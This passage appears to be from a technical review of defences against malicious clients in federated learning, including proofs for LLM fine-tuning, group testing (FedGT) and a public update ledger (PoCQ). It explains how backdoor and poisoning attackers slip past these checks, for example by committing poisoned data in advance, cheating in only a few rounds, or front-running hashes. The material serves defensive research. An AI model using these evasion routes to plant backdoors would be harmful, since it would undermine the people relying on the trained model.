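For large language models, proofs are practical mainly when training changes only a small add-on to the model. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and 0.18 seconds to check the final proof for a whole run. These systems run on data-centre graphics processors, which a hospital could rent but a phone does not have.

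A server could require fewer proofs by auditing at random. Each client would commit to its update in every round, and the server would then demand proofs for 5% of the rounds. A client that cheats in 60 rounds has a 95% chance of failing at least one audit because it can't produce a proof, but a client that cheats in only five has a 23% chance. In one experiment by Zeng and colleagues, five attack rounds were enough to plant a working backdoor.

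### Whether the data are true

A training proof shows that an update came from the committed data, but the data may be false. Tan and colleagues assume that someone has authenticated the dataset, and they exclude forged data from their threat model. They note that earlier work on training proofs makes the same assumption.

In *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning*, Lee, Heiss and colleagues (2024) try to close this gap with certified devices. A medical sensor signs its measurements, and the client proves that the signature is valid and that it computed the update from the signed data. On a very small network, proving took 43 seconds for a batch of 10 examples and 155 seconds for a batch of 40. Checking the signatures accounted for less than 10 seconds of this.

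The server then has to trust whoever certifies the devices, and Lee and colleagues point out that a dishonest authority could certify faulty or non-existent ones. Signed measurements can also be misleading. A scanner can sign an image, but a doctor supplies the diagnosis, so a hospital could still attach false labels unless someone trustworthy signs those too. An attacker could also put a real white sticker in front of a certified scanner.

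Several other schemes prove less than their names suggest:

- The "proof of training" in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) shows only that a client's model reaches a claimed accuracy on a public dataset. A model with a backdoor can pass this test.
- Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, prove that the server excluded outliers and combined the rest correctly, much like the proof that accompanies the three-sigma rule. Clients can still send any weights they like.
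- Liang and colleagues prove how well a finished model does on tests that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the model. The cost doesn't depend on the length of training, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to test for it.

Statistical checks, which take less computation, look for signs that a model trained on the declared data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) points out that these signs can all be present even when the trainer has also added undeclared poisoned data.

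### Testing groups of clients

Under secure aggregation, the server sees only sums of updates. In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) look for malicious clients by testing overlapping groups, a technique developed to find infected people with few tests.

Suppose at most one of six hospitals is malicious. Group 1 consists of hospitals A, B and C, group 2 of A, D and E, group 3 of B, D and F, and group 4 of C, E and F. The server learns the sum of the updates in each group and tests whether the group contains a malicious hospital. If groups 1 and 2 test positive and groups 3 and 4 test negative, the negative tests clear every hospital except A, so A must be malicious.

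This reasoning fails when there is more than one attacker or a test is wrong. If A and F are both malicious, all four groups test positive, but the same would happen if the attackers were B and E, or C and D. If only A is malicious but group 3 also tests positive by mistake, the results look as if at least two of A, B and D are malicious.

Overlapping groups also reveal more than separate ones. If the server adds the sums for groups 1 and 2 and subtracts the sums for the other two groups, it gets twice the difference between A's update and F's. This result depends on only two hospitals' updates, even though every group has three hospitals. In their main experiments, Xhemrishi and colleagues assign 15 clients to eight overlapping groups of four, chosen so that every such combination involves at least four clients.

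The server tests each group's combined model on 100 clean examples of its own. It clusters the groups by how well their models perform and by a one-number summary of their weights, then treats the best-performing cluster as clean and all other groups as contaminated. Next, it calculates how likely each client is to be malicious given all eight results, assuming that each test is wrong 5% of the time. One version of FedGT estimates the number of malicious clients and flags that many. The other flags every client whose likelihood exceeds a threshold.

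Xhemrishi and colleagues tested attackers who labeled one class of images as another. They report an average of the missed and wrongly flagged clients, each as a share of all clients. The table converts this average into the number of mistakes among 15 clients. ISIC2019 is a collection of skin-lesion photographs that differ considerably between clients.

| Dataset | Wrong group tests | Mistakes, estimated-number version | Mistakes, threshold version |
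|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.4% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.2% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| ISIC2019 | 19.5% | 2.6 | 5.9 |

These error rates are high, given that the experiments had at most five malicious clients. If the averages give equal weight to every number of malicious clients from zero to five, a rule that accused nobody would make 2.5 mistakes on average.

FedGT did protect the model. With five attackers on CIFAR-10, the share of attacked images that received the attacker's label fell from nearly 40% to 5% with the threshold version and to 18% with the other version. On the skin photographs, both versions limited the attack better than an ideal server that removed only the malicious clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that some benign clients had such unusual data that removing them helped the model. FedGT gains this accuracy by wrongly accusing clients like the screening centre.

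The group test is the weakest part of the method. Label flipping lowers accuracy on the attacked class, which the server can measure with clean examples. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged would probably pass the test. The server also runs the tests in only one round, so a client that behaved honestly in that round could escape detection. If every group tests positive, FedGT flags all 15 clients. With five malicious clients placed at random, there is up to a 20% chance that every group contains one. The exact calculation becomes too slow for thousands of clients, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of tests.

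### A public record of updates

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) separates violations that a record can prove from behaviour that only looks suspicious. The system has no central server, and its clients share a public ledger. In each round, a client first publishes the size of its update in each of the network's four layers and a signed hash of the update, a short code that changes if the update changes at all. Once all the hashes are published, the client reveals its update to four to six other clients, which compare its size and direction with those of the other updates they hold. These clients then publish their votes and the measurements they based them on.

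The system permanently removes a client if its revealed update does not match the hash or the published sizes, if its hash repeats an earlier one, or if its vote contradicts its own measurements. The system only lowers a client's reputation for a suspicious update, which can lead to a temporary suspension.

In tests with 20 clients, the ledger exposed all four clients that resubmitted their own old updates and all four that copied another client's update. It also exposed every client that voted against all the updates it judged, even when nine of the 20 did so. These checks removed no honest clients. The system caught none of the four copiers when they slightly altered the copied update, because this changed its hash. The altered copies did little harm, with accuracy at 77.2%, compared with 77.6% without an attack.

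The rule against copying may let an attacker get an honest client removed, although Abed and colleagues say that no honest client can trigger permanent removal. An attacker that sees an honest client's hash before the ledger records it could publish the same hash first. The honest client would then look like the copier. The attacker would be removed too, because it couldn't reveal an update that matches the hash.

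The statistical checks have the same weaknesses as the methods in earlier sections. When clients' data differed, they rejected 93% of updates with added random noise and 91% of those with reversed signs, but only 5% to 8% of those from two attacks designed to stay within the benign range. They rejected none of the ALIE updates, which were closer to the typical direction than honest updates were, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 compared with 0.23.

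The checks also fail when half the clients reverse their updates. In a test with 20 clients, accuracy stayed at 77.6% with eight such attackers but fell to 13.2% with ten, and the system then excluded 96% of honest updates. Eleven attackers who added independent noise did much less harm, because their errors did not point in a common direction.

### What the protocol definition leaves out

A data poisoner can pass every provable check in this section. It commits to its falsely labelled scans, trains on them as instructed, proves that it did so, and publishes a hash that matches its update. The server is right to treat this client as honest under the protocol definition.

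If the 20 attackers in Jia and colleagues' default Scaling attack committed to their poisoned data at the start, a server that relied on training proofs would flag none of them. On CIFAR-10, the model would still give the attacker's label to 68% of the images with the trigger.
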